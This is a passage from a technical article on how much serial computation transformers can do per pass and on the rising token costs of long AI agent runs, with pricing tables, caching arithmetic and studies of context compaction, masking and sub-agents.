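| In proportion to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can track, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | The order of a shuffled deck |
| In proportion to n² | Also any problem a Turing machine can solve in n² steps | Whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | The circuit value problem |

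A logarithmic amount of writing adds nothing because so few texts have that length. If tokens are zeros and ones, there are only n texts of log₂ n tokens, and a circuit can test all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal gave a slightly looser limit for this case, which Li and colleagues tightened to TC0 for a simplified number format. For input lengths of practical interest, this means a few words of reasoning don't add much, and the amount of writing has to grow with the length of the problem.

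The positive results prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assumed an idealised form of attention, spread evenly over the best matches, and a slightly modified way of normalising vectors. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a newer theorem that uses the standard form of attention. It states that transformers with unlimited written reasoning can simulate any Turing machine, as long as precision grows with the logarithm of the length.

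Real models have fixed precision and may fail to write the text that a proof requires. According to *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, the length of the sequences that a transformer can be made to output grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt. Beyond a critical length, the share of sequences it can be made to output falls exponentially. More passes do not remove this limit, which holds even with unlimited context and computation time. It helps explain why models suddenly fail at copying long strings.

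### Diffusion models and decisions

A process can run for many rounds without adding serial depth. A diffusion model, for example, refines random noise into an answer over many rounds. Developers use these models mainly for images and video, but some language models also work this way. Liu and colleagues proved that if one pass of the underlying network stays in TC0, the whole diffusion model stays in TC0 too, even with infinitely many rounds.

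The proof relies on an earlier result on how fast diffusion converges. With T rounds, the error from stopping early is roughly d/T, where d is the number of dimensions in which the answer can vary. If d stays fixed as the problem gets harder, a constant number of rounds gives the right answer more than half the time. A majority vote over many copies running in parallel then removes the randomness. The result also makes intuitive sense, because training teaches the network to estimate the clean answer from a noisy version. At the start the input is all noise, so an accurate estimate already requires solving the problem.

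The theorem does not apply if the answer grows with the problem, as it would if a diffusion model wrote out pages of reasoning. It also assumes the network has learned its denoising task well. The experiments Liu and colleagues cite fit the theory. In one, a diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024.

Their other theorem is more relevant to agents because it concerns decisions that lead to further decisions. They built artificial decision problems out of circuits that are hard to evaluate in parallel. If TC is smaller than P, even choosing roughly optimal actions in these problems requires serial computation, and any parallel rule for choosing them can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case.

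It is unclear how far this extends to ordinary decisions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can be inherently serial in general while a parallel method handles most of the cases that come up. An approximate answer may also be good enough in practice, as when a planner looks only a few moves ahead. For problems harder than P, the amount of computation may matter more than its order. Liu and colleagues call for more experiments to measure how serial real tasks are.

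Some experiments favour depth. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, a control network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 4,096. On mathematics tests, Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck found that longer chains of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. The mathematics result is more useful here because it compares serial and parallel uses of the same token budget.

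### Do agents need a different kind of model?

A recurrent network, an older design, keeps a vector as its memory and updates it with each new input. Each update depends on the previous one, so the network's serial depth grows with the length of the input even if it writes nothing. Keiblinger (2025) argues in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* that long-running agents need this property. An agent sees only part of its environment at a time, and commands can have side effects that it never observes directly, so it may have to work out the current state by going through its whole history in order. Keiblinger predicts that a model with a fixed number of layers will fail once the history requires more sequential operations than the layers can perform.

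In one of his tests, the model has to track a position in a maze. It sees each attempted move and usually whether the move succeeded, but in 20% of cases the outcome is hidden, and the model has to work it out from the layout and its current position. The recurrent network in the test was a long short-term memory network (LSTM).

| Model | Accuracy with 32 hidden outcomes | Accuracy with 64 hidden outcomes |
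|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1 layer | 99% | 94% |
| Transformer, 1 layer | 61% | 46% |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 93% | 83% |

In another test, models had to predict how a short program would end. The program could jump forwards, so whether an instruction ran depended on the results of earlier ones. Guessing would give about 50%. On new programs with up to eight blocks of code, a one-layer LSTM reached 97%, while the best transformer reached 68%, despite scoring 99% on the programs it had trained on. With at most four blocks, transformers of two to seven layers scored nearly 100% on their training programs but only 74% to 82% on new ones. The transformers seem to have memorised the examples instead of learning a general method, so the test may show more about how transformers learn than about how much depth they have.

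Keiblinger also asked commercial models, including GPT-5-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to reconstruct a file from a series of edits, with written reasoning set to the minimum. Accuracy fell as the number of edits rose, and it collapsed when the edits were shown without surrounding lines. He concedes that the models could have kept track with enough written reasoning, and that an agent can simply print the file again. These are large concessions, since today's agents do both, but his argument still applies when an agent hasn't recorded the state recently. If an agent changes a system for 50 turns without noting its state, it must reconstruct that state in a single pass, spend tokens working it out, or inspect the system again.

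Keiblinger also trained a model that reads whole terminal screens and passes information between them through an LSTM. After 4,000 training steps, its error was 4.69 with sequences of two screens and 0.61 with sequences of 1,024. Each step at the longest length took 20 minutes. He reports no visible difference between the model's output and that of ordinary language models, and he expects that planning abilities would require sequences of at least 100,000 screens. The evidence for replacing transformers in agents therefore comes mainly from small artificial tasks.

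### Repeating layers and reasoning without words

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it outputs a token, which adds depth without adding parameters or text. Liu and colleagues report that a transformer that repeats its layers a number of times proportional to log n can solve problems in TC1, the class in which depth grows with log n. Tracking the shuffled deck is one of these problems, because the loops can do the rounds of pairwise merging. For Rule 110, a logarithmic number of loops would not be enough unless P is much easier to parallelise than theorists think.

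In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, and its scores on reasoning tests improved when they allowed more loops. Another approach is to feed the final vector back in as the next input, without turning it into a token. A vector can carry much more information than a token, which holds at most about 15 bits when the vocabulary has 32,000 entries. When Shibo Hao and colleagues tried this in 2024, it beat written reasoning on a logic task that required search but did worse on school mathematics problems.

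Both methods increase the depth available for each token, so they weaken the premise that a pass has a fixed number of sequential operations. The operations still take just as long, because each loop has to wait for the previous one to finish.

### Why speed matters

Written reasoning removes the limit on depth, but it takes time. At the 200 tokens a second used in the earlier examples, ten million tokens of reasoning in which each part depends on the last take about 14 hours. More chips can serve other users or try other approaches at the same time. They can also speed up each pass by sharing its work, until moving data between chips adds more time than splitting the calculation saves.

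Faster generation does help. Liu and colleagues recommend hardware with very fast memory close to the processors, such as the large single-wafer chips made by Cerebras. In August 2025, Cerebras advertised about 3,000 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. At that speed, ten million tokens take just under an hour. Software can also save time through speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This works best when the text is predictable, so it helps least where each token depends on a calculation the small model can't do.

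An agent can also hand serial work to a conventional program, which could run Rule 110 for 1,000 rows almost instantly. The remaining delay comes from work that nobody can write as code in advance, such as reading a test result and deciding what to try next. For that work, the model's generation speed sets a minimum time that adding parallel chips cannot reduce.

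## Why long agent runs cost more as the context grows

A long run gets more expensive as written reasoning and tool results pile up in the context. The model attends to more text on each pass, and each turn sends all of that text to the model again. Caching makes the repeated text much cheaper, so cost estimates that ignore it can be several times too high.

### The arithmetic of one pass

A rough formula for the work in one pass is

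operations per pass ≈ 2P + 4 × L × d × n

where P is the number of parameters the model uses on a token, L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vectors and n is the number of tokens in the context. The first term is 2P because the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. In a model such as LongCat-Flash, P is much smaller than the total number of parameters.

The second term comes from attention. In each layer, comparing the newest token's query with one key takes d multiplications and about d additions. Adding the matching value to the weighted sum takes the same number of operations. The total is about 4d operations for each token in the context, in each of L layers.

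Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. For a model of this shape, the first term is 140 billion operations at any context length, and each token in the context adds another 2.6 million.

| Tokens in the context | Operations on parameters (billions) | Operations for attention (billions) | Attention's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 140 | 2.6 | 2% |
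| 10,000 | 140 | 26 | 16% |
| 53,000 | 140 | 139 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 262 | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 140 | 2,621 | 95% |

The two terms are equal at about 53,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention takes about 19 times as many operations as everything else. Llama models of this shape can't process nearly that many tokens, and models with million-token contexts often use forms of attention that need fewer operations, so the last row is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

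### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

The KV cache holds a key and a value for every token in each of the model's 80 layers. If each key and each value has 8,192 numbers, and each number takes two bytes, the cache needs 2 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 2.6 megabytes, per token. A context of 100,000 tokens would need 262 gigabytes, almost twice the 140 gigabytes that the model's parameters take.

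Llama 3 70B needs an eighth of this memory. Each of its layers runs 64 smaller attention calculations side by side, and groups of eight share one set of keys and values. The cache takes 0.33 megabytes per token, which is 33 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens and 328 gigabytes for a million. Sharing doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because each of the 64 calculations still compares its own query with the keys.

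Reading the parameters and the cache from memory on every pass usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 990 trillion operations a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second. To use its full arithmetic speed, it must do almost 300 operations for every byte it reads. When the model writes for a single user, it does one operation per byte of parameters and eight per byte of cache. On eight H100s with a context of 100,000 tokens, reading the memory takes at least 6.4 milliseconds per pass, while the arithmetic could take as little as 0.05 milliseconds.

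Providers use their chips more efficiently by serving many users in the same pass. The hardware reads the parameters once and uses them for every user in the pass. But each user has a different context, so the hardware must store and read a separate cache for each.

Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. Loading the parameters leaves about 500, enough for caches covering 1.5 million tokens. That could be 150 users with 10,000 tokens each, 15 users with 100,000, or one user with a million. When the memory is full, reading all of it takes about 24 milliseconds, so each user gets about 40 tokens a second. In total, the machine writes about 6,000 tokens a second when each context has 10,000 tokens and about 600 when each has 100,000. A token written late in a long run can therefore use ten times as much machine time as one written near the start, even though the user waits equally long for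 both.

When the model reads new text, by contrast, the hardware reads the parameters once for thousands of prompt tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, this model needs about 2.7 × 10^16 operations, roughly half of them for attention. Eight H100s would take at least 3.4 seconds. Processing the whole prompt again at every turn would repeat this delay.

### Why total input grows with the square of the turns

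Suppose each turn adds t tokens to the context and the model reads the whole context every time. It reads t tokens in the first turn, 2t in the second and 3t in the third. Over T turns, it reads

t × (1 + 2 + … + T) = t × T × (T + 1) / 2

tokens, which is about t × T² / 2 when T is large. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens per turn for 100 turns reads about five million tokens, although its context never exceeds 100,000. If it continues for another 100 turns, the total rises to about 20 million.

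Real runs begin with a fixed block of instructions and tool descriptions, which can be large. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents*, Chen and Shi (2026) found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sent about 29,000 tokens of descriptions, covering about 31 tools, with every request. When users had connected outside services, the descriptions took up 44,000 to 65,000 tokens.

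With a fixed block of C_0 tokens, the total becomes

C_0 × T + t × T × (T − 1) / 2

If C_0 is 29,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000, the fixed block makes up most of the total input until turn 59. Cost therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns in shorter runs, and the quadratic term becomes important only in longer ones.

### How prefix caching changes the bill

With prefix caching, the provider keeps the KV cache from one turn to the next and processes only the new text. For the 100-turn run above, this would cut the 70-billion-parameter model's arithmetic by a factor of about 42.

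The total computation for attention grows with the square of the number of turns, because each new token attends to all the tokens before it.

Providers pass on part of the saving. The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* as of late November and early December 2026. New input that the developer wants to reuse costs more than ordinary input because the provider has to store that input's keys and values.

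| Model | New input | New input, stored for reuse | Input read from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 for 5 minutes, $16 for an hour | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 for 5 minutes, $8 for an hour | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $2.50 for 5 minutes, $4 for an hour | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $10 for 30 minutes, $20 for 12 hours | $0.40 | $40 |
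| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $2.50 for 30 minutes, $5 for 12 hours | $0.10 | $10 |

Suppose an agent using Fable 5.2 starts with 1,000 tokens. In every turn, the model writes 300 tokens and its tools return 700. Each turn follows within five minutes of the last, so the cache never expires.

| Turns | Total input (millions of tokens) | Bill without caching | New input | Re-reading | Output | Bill with caching |
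|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | $41.60 | $1.00 | $0.99 | $1.20 | $3.19 |
| 200 | 20 | $163.20 | $2.00 | $3.98 | $2.40 | $8.38 |
| 400 | 80 | $646.40 | $4.00 | $15.96 | $4.80 | $24.76 |
| 800 | 320 | $2,572.80 | $8.00 | $63.92 | $9.60 | $81.52 |

Caching reduces the cost of the 800-turn run from more than $2,500 to about $80. But the cost of re-reading still quadruples each time the number of turns doubles. After about 110 turns, the agent spends more per turn on re-reading old text than on new input and output combined. The average cost per turn rises from three cents in the 100-turn run to ten cents in the 800-turn run.

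The quadratic term consists almost entirely of cached tokens, so the price of cached input matters most for long runs. That price has fallen faster than the prices of ordinary input and output. In November 2026, OpenAI cut its top model's input and output prices by 20% and its cached input price by 60%, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic charges a tenth of the ordinary input price for cached tokens on most models, but a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. When OpenAI released cheaper models in September, it attributed the lower prices to "improvements in caching and inference", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*.

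These prices track the provider's costs only loosely. Providers charge for cached input once per turn, but the hardware reads the cache again for every token the model writes. The charge for cached input is therefore the same whether the model writes ten tokens in a turn or 10,000. Google's price list for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from earlier in 2026, reflects the cost of memory more directly. Google charged $0.20 per million tokens to read cached input, plus $4.50 per million tokens for each hour it stored them. At those rates, storing 100,000 tokens for an hour cost 45 cents, while reading them once cost two cents.

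### When the discount disappears

If an agent's cache expires, it has to pay to process its context again. Suppose an agent with 500,000 tokens of context starts a long test run, and the cache expires before the results come back. On Fable 5.2, processing and storing those tokens again costs $5, while reading them from the cache would have cost $0.10.

The beginning of the context also has to stay exactly the same, because changing an instruction near the start invalidates the cache for everything after it. A setting can count as part of the beginning, so OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* advises developers to leave the overall reasoning setting unchanged during a conversation and to request more or less reasoning through an item added later.

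Switching to a cheaper model for an easy turn can cost more than it saves for the same reason. The cheaper model has no cache for the conversation, so it has to process the whole context again. Kumar shows that, leaving output aside, the switch saves money only if the cheaper model's price for new input is below the stronger model's price for cached input. At current prices, most switches away from Fable 5.2 don't meet this condition. Sonnet 5.5 charges $2 per million tokens for new input, ten times what Fable 5.2 charges for cached input. Reading a context of 50,000 tokens would therefore cost ten cents with Sonnet and one cent with Fable, while Sonnet's cheaper output would save less than a cent on 300 tokens.

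Some models also cost more per token when the prompt is long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for its previous top model, gives a threshold of 272,000 input tokens. Above that, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices for the entire request and raises the output price by half. As a context grows from 270,000 to 274,000 tokens, the cost of re-reading it rises from about 27 cents to about 55 cents. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard prices also apply only below 272,000 tokens, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Google doubled the input and cached prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens.

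For most of its recent models, Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token prompt as for a 9,000-token one. However, the small Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and the higher price applies even to the cached part of the prompt.

### What 600 coding runs cost

The examples so far use invented runs. In *TurnCost*, Kumar calculated costs for 600 real runs from a public collection of more than 200,000, in which agents tried to resolve issues in software projects written in nine programming languages. Kumar took 150 runs from each of the four pairings of an open model (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B or MiniMax-M2.5) with an agent program (OpenHands or SWE-agent).

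The collection had the text of each conversation but no record of tokens or charges. Kumar therefore rebuilt the context at every turn, counted the tokens and simulated a cache that never expired or failed. Kumar priced cached tokens at a tenth of the ordinary input price.

On these assumptions, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache. Pricing all input at the ordinary rate overestimated the cost by a factor of 7.1 on average, rising from 5.3 for runs under 40 turns to 8.0 for those over 130. Kumar found that several studies of how to make agents cheaper had priced their runs this way, so the savings they reported are relative to an overestimated cost.

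The sevenfold figure depends on near-perfect caching. If the cache works only 90% as well, the overstatement falls to 4.0 times, and at 50% it falls to 1.45 times. In practice, providers delete caches after a while and sometimes send a request to a machine that doesn't have the right one. But cached input is cheaper on the newest models than Kumar assumed. At Fable 5.2's discount, the same calculation would give roughly 14 times.

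Results for another agent support the same conclusion, using reported costs instead of a simulated cache. *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of 911,000 tokens over 51 turns per task, at a cost of $0.504. At Sonnet 4.5's ordinary input price of $3 per million tokens, the same usage would have cost at least $2.73, more than five times as much.

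Kumar also compared two possible explanations for why some runs cost more than others: the number of turns and the average size of the tool results. The number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, and the size of the results for 4%. The tenth of runs with the most turns had a median of 168 turns, compared with 36 in the tenth with the fewest, and their median cost was seven times higher. Their tool results were smaller, at 334 tokens compared with 655.

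Cost rose as the number of turns to the power of 1.23. Doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3, well short of the fourfold increase expected if re-reading the context were the only cost. This fits the formulas above, because the costs of output, new input and the fixed block all grow in proportion to the number of turns. With cheap caching, they make up much of the bill until a run gets very long. The smaller tool results in longer runs also slowed the growth of their contexts.

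### What the correlation does and does not imply

Turns and cost are correlated partly because cost is a sum over turns. Kumar acknowledges this and doesn't claim that removing turns would save as much as the correlation suggests. An agent may take 150 turns because the bug is hard, and stopping it at 75 might leave the bug unfixed.

The 4% is the share of the variation in cost that the average size of tool results explains, not the tool results' share of the bill. If that average were the same in every run, it would explain none of the variation, even if tool results made up most of the context. Tool results accounted for 66% to 74% of the growth in context. Kumar calculated that shrinking every result to 5% of its size would save 48% to 60% of the bill, assuming the shrinking was free and did not harm the work. Size explains 4% of the variation when considered alone, but adding it to an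 analysis that already includes the number of turns raises the share explained from 84% to 94.5%.

The sample also excluded runs that reached the maximum number of turns, which are the longest and may include agents that kept re-reading large files. It had no runs by the strongest commercial models. Kumar's token counts could be off by 10% to 20% because they came from a single tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) instead of each model's own.

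### Where the tokens come from

Chen and Shi reached a similar conclusion about turns from a different kind of study. They work on Paritok, a program that sits between a coding agent and the model and shortens what the agent sends. By switching each of its functions on and off, they could measure how much each one saved.

The number of turns varied so much that it obscured the effect of compressing files. The same task with the same settings took from 7 to 18 turns. In one comparison, the session with compression cost $0.638 over 18 turns and the one without it cost $0.230 over 7. In another, compression appeared to save money, at $0.268 over 10 turns against $0.469 over 16. In both cases, the session with fewer turns was cheaper, and cost rose a little faster than the number of turns. These are only a few sessions, but they come from commercial agents, which Kumar's sample lacks.

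Removing irrelevant tool descriptions cut about 21,000 tokens from every request. Compressing files cut the input per turn by only about 2% in one test, but the saving accumulated because later turns re-read the shorter version. When Chen and Shi made the same bug-finding request five times in a row in one session, the total saving from compression grew roughly as 3,350 × N² tokens, where N is the number of requests. By that formula, it overtakes the total saving from removing tool descriptions after about six requests.

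Five requests are too few to establish that growth is quadratic, though re-reading makes it likely. The saving after five requests was 83,710 tokens, worth about 2.5 cents at the cached price Chen and Shi used. They have a commercial reason to favour their own product, but their results reflect poorly on compression, the feature such products usually advertise. OpenAI's Codex gained almost nothing from removing tool descriptions because it has only about nine tools.

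Wang and colleagues ran Mini SWE Agent, a minimal coding agent, on 500 real software issues and sorted the tokens in each turn by what the agent was doing. Reading and searching files took 76.1% of tokens, running programs took 12.1%, and editing took 11.8%.

In Kumar's runs, by contrast, edits accounted for 51.8% of the tokens that tools returned, while reading files and running programs together accounted for 43.7%. Much of the difference probably comes from the tools. The editing tools in Kumar's sample return the surrounding part of the file after each change, so an edit also works as a read. Mini SWE Agent edits files with ordinary commands, which usually print little. Also, Kumar's breakdown covers only the tokens that tools returned, while Wang and colleagues count all the tokens used in a turn. In both studies, a large part of the context is probably source code that the agent needed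 to see.

The cost of re-reading is roughly the size of the context multiplied by the number of turns, and the three studies cover different parts of it. Wang and colleagues break down what fills the context, Chen and Shi give figures for the tool descriptions repeated on every turn, and Kumar's correlation concerns how often an agent re-reads this material. None of these findings justifies ignoring either the size of the context or the number of turns.

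The amount of text an agent reads can also affect how many turns it takes, so the two are hard to separate. Wang and colleagues used a small model to remove irrelevant lines from files before the agent read them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average number of turns fell from 51.0 to 41.7, the cost fell by 27%, and the agent solved 360 issues instead of 353. But when GLM-4.6 answered questions about code, trimming the files increased the number of turns. On one project, it took 25 turns instead of 18, apparently because it opened more files before answering, although it still used less than half as many tokens.

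### A ceiling on the cost of each turn

The size of the context window limits how much re-reading the context can cost per turn. Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens. Reading all of them from the cache costs 20 cents, which is the most that re-reading can add to a turn while the cache works. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's latest top model, with up to 128,000 tokens of output.

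Once a run reaches the context limit, its total cost grows in proportion to the number of turns rather than quadratically. Suppose the Fable 5.2 agent that adds 1,000 tokens per turn continues for 10,000 turns. Re-reading would cost about $10,000 if the window had no limit, but at most $2,000 if the context were held just below a million tokens. If the agent replaced its context with a short summary each time the window filled up, the average context would be about half as long and re-reading would cost about $1,000. Summarising more often would save more, but it would also make the agent more likely to lose something it needs later.

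## Ways to keep the context small, and what they lose

A fixed limit on the context makes an agent's total input grow in proportion to the number of turns instead of its square. Dadhich (2026), in *Agentic Context Management*, works out how much this saves when each turn adds t tokens. Over T turns, an agent that sends its whole history every time reads more than an agent limited to W tokens by a factor of

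t × (T + 1) / (2 × W)

With t = 500 and W = 4,000, the factor is about 6 after 100 turns and 13 after 200.

Dadhich works for Maximem, which sells a context-management service, and the calculation leaves out prefix caching. With caching, a smaller context can cost more. Suppose an agent stays at 4,000 tokens by dropping its oldest text every turn, which invalidates the cache. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the input for 100 turns would cost about $3.20, while sending the whole history with caching would cost about $1.00. Dropping old text would become cheaper only after about 540 turns. It is usually better to make large, infrequent cuts to the context.

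Most runs are too short to need these methods. *ReFold* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which only 7.8% of agent sessions ran long enough that the program had to shorten the context. But those sessions used 44.2% of all the tokens.

### Summarising old context

The usual method is compaction, which replaces older context with a shorter summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a typical version. When the space left in the context falls below a threshold, the program prompts the model to summarise what it will need to continue. The run then resumes with the summary and the most recent turns. If the context fills up again, the model summarises the old summary along with everything that came after it.

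*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that summarizing an agent's history removes 90% to 99% of the tokens. Two summaries of the same history may keep different information, and agents often have to rediscover what they had just learned.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compaction reduces an agent's chance of finishing a task. The study took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and interrupted a successful run 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. Twelve models each summarized the history in about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from each summary, with only as many further actions as the successful run had needed. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models.

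How much the agent lost depended on where its progress was stored. A coding agent's edits remain in its files, but the evidence a search agent has found exists only in its context. Chen and colleagues also had the coding agent continue with no history, starting either from the files as it had left them when interrupted or from the original files.

| Point of interruption | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, edited files but no history | Coding, original files and no history |
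|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Search got harder as the agent gathered more evidence to fit into the summary. Coding got easier as more of the work was in the files. Early in a coding task, the summary did not help.

This test is harsher than ordinary use. The coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, which no real agent would have needed to summarise, and a tenth of such a history is a few hundred tokens. The limit on actions was also tight, so the agent might have failed some tasks even with its full history.

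Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested compaction on much longer runs, in which agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs or trained small models. Each agent summarised its context whenever it reached a set length, which they varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The OpenAI models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run at the lowest setting, while none of the three main models averaged more than two at the highest. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, but the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

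None of the other methods Salle and colleagues tried did better than having the model summarise its own work. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult didn't help. Some ways of saving money lowered scores. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, though Opus 4.6's score did not clearly change. These results come from a few tasks with two runs per setting, so the researchers could easily have missed small effects. The agents could also recover most of what they lost by re-reading their files, which is why Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks compaction-friendly.

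### Removing old tool output

A simpler method, called masking, replaces the results of old tool calls with a short placeholder. The agent can still see that it opened a file twenty turns ago, but not what the file contained. In 2025, Tobias Lindenbauer and colleagues found that masking solved as many software issues as summarising did, at a lower cost. Salle and colleagues point out that those runs were much shorter than their own and that both methods kept the original instructions in the context.

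Masking was less economical when Su and colleagues compared six strategies on 50 software issues with a context limit of about 16,000 tokens. Each newly masked result invalidated the cache for everything after it. In one run they traced, the cached share of input fell from 84% to 23%. The lost caching added 5.1 cents per task, or 31% of the total cost of about 16 cents. Summarising cost 11.4 cents per task, although writing the summaries added about two and a half minutes.

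Masking doesn't guarantee that the context stays within a limit either. It cut tool output's share of peak memory use from 59% to less than 30%, but the agent's own commands and reasoning kept accumulating, and the total stayed close to the limit.

*SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that lets the agent get the removed text back. The program sends any tool result over 10 kilobytes in full twice, then replaces it with a short excerpt and a label that the agent can use to retrieve the rest. On 51 long tasks with Claude Opus 5, this cut token use by 39% and the cost from $1,741 to $1,176, while the average score rose from 44.8 to 47.0. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it cut the cost by only 5%, and the score rose from 44.8 to 47.2.

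The complete SoL-Pi system adds three more methods. One of them summarises the context when the agent completes part of its plan, but only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of rebuilding the cache. Together, the four methods cut costs by a third with either model, and the agents kept about 94% of their original scores. On a separate set of 63 terminal tasks, SoL-Pi cut costs by 26%, but the agent solved 15 tasks instead of 18. SoL-Pi therefore seems to reduce quality somewhat, though differences this small could be due to chance.

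### Folding finished turns

ReFold removes whole turns, including what the model wrote. In each turn, the model adds a one-line description of what it is doing and lists any recent turns whose output it no longer needs. The program replaces those turns with their one-line descriptions. If the agent reads the same text twice, the program replaces the second copy with a pointer to the first.

ReFold keeps the full history outside the context, and the agent can retrieve any turn. ReFold adds the retrieved text at the end of the context, so the cache stays valid, and it rewrites older turns only once every three turns. In a test on recorded runs, 87% of the input came from the cache with this schedule, compared with 51% when ReFold rewrote the context every turn.

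Su and colleagues ran two Qwen models on five sets of 50 software and terminal tasks, with and without ReFold. With ReFold, the models solved between one fewer and three more tasks per set. ReFold cut tokens by 18% to 60%, peak KV cache memory by 30% to 58%, and cost by 2% to 45%.

The memory savings mattered most when many agents shared the same hardware. With 48 agents running at once on two graphics cards, the system solved 32 of 50 tasks with ReFold and 7 without it, because without ReFold the cache filled up and requests had to wait.

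ReFold does not cap the size of the context, because it keeps unfinished turns in full. When Su and colleagues combined it with summarising at a 16,000-token limit, the number of summaries per task fell from 5.0 to 3.3. ReFold works best for postponing lossy summaries.

### Recording what the agent has already read

Agents also waste context by repeating work. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,840 cases in which an agent running MiniMax M2.5 re-read unchanged text while working on 500 software issues, about 12 per issue. The paper's system, Ledger, records which parts of each file the agent has read and which files have changed since.

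Before each turn, Ledger adds a short list of this information to the end of the context. It also checks each command before running it. If the agent asks for text that is unchanged and still in the context, Ledger points to the earlier copy instead of printing it again. If the agent repeats a test without having edited anything, Ledger runs the test but adds a warning. Ledger does all of this with fixed rules and makes no extra calls to a model.

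Ledger raised the number of issues MiniMax M2.5 solved from 379 to 405 and cut the total cost by 32%. With GPT-5 mini, the number rose from 281 to 321 and the cost fell by 29%. On MiniMax M2.5, the list alone cut model calls from about 30,200 to 21,300 but added only six solved issues. Checking commands added 23 solved issues but barely reduced the calls.

When the researchers added Ledger to OpenAI's Codex agent, again with MiniMax M2.5, the agent solved 17 more issues at 24% lower cost. Re-reading fell by only 6%, so most of the saving came from shorter runs. Each result comes from one attempt per issue, and all the issues came from Python projects.

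### Splitting work among sub-agents

An agent can also hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which starts with an empty context and returns only its result, so its searches and mistakes never enter the main agent's context. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to decide when to do this. Sub-agents could create sub-agents of their own. For comparison, they also trained the same models to work alone.

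The tests were web research, questions about very long transcripts, and a crafting game in which the agent makes items out of other items. The token counts below cover only tasks on which both kinds of agent had some success.

| Test | Score, single agent | Score, with sub-agents | Tokens, single agent | Tokens, with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crafting tasks | 20% | 88% | 8,619,000 | 1,225,000 |
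| Long transcripts | 0.20 | 0.32 | 15,100 | 324,800 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 19,900 | 561,400 |

On hard crafting tasks, sub-agents cut the number of tokens by a factor of seven because no agent had to re-read a long history. On the transcripts, they used 21 times as many tokens as the single agent, and on web research 28 times as many. The sub-agents read the transcripts in full, while the single agent had learned to search them for keywords, which used few tokens but often gave wrong answers.

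Even the sevenfold saving in tokens might not save money. Nearly all of the single agent's tokens were cached input, while each sub-agent processed new instructions and the group wrote almost three times as much output. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, and assuming perfect caching as the researchers did, the single agent's tokens would cost about $1.12 per task and the sub-agents' about $1.29.

Extra computation doesn't fully explain the better scores. The single agent solved only 48% of the hard crafting tasks even with 25 attempts at each, which took about twice as many steps as the sub-agents needed.

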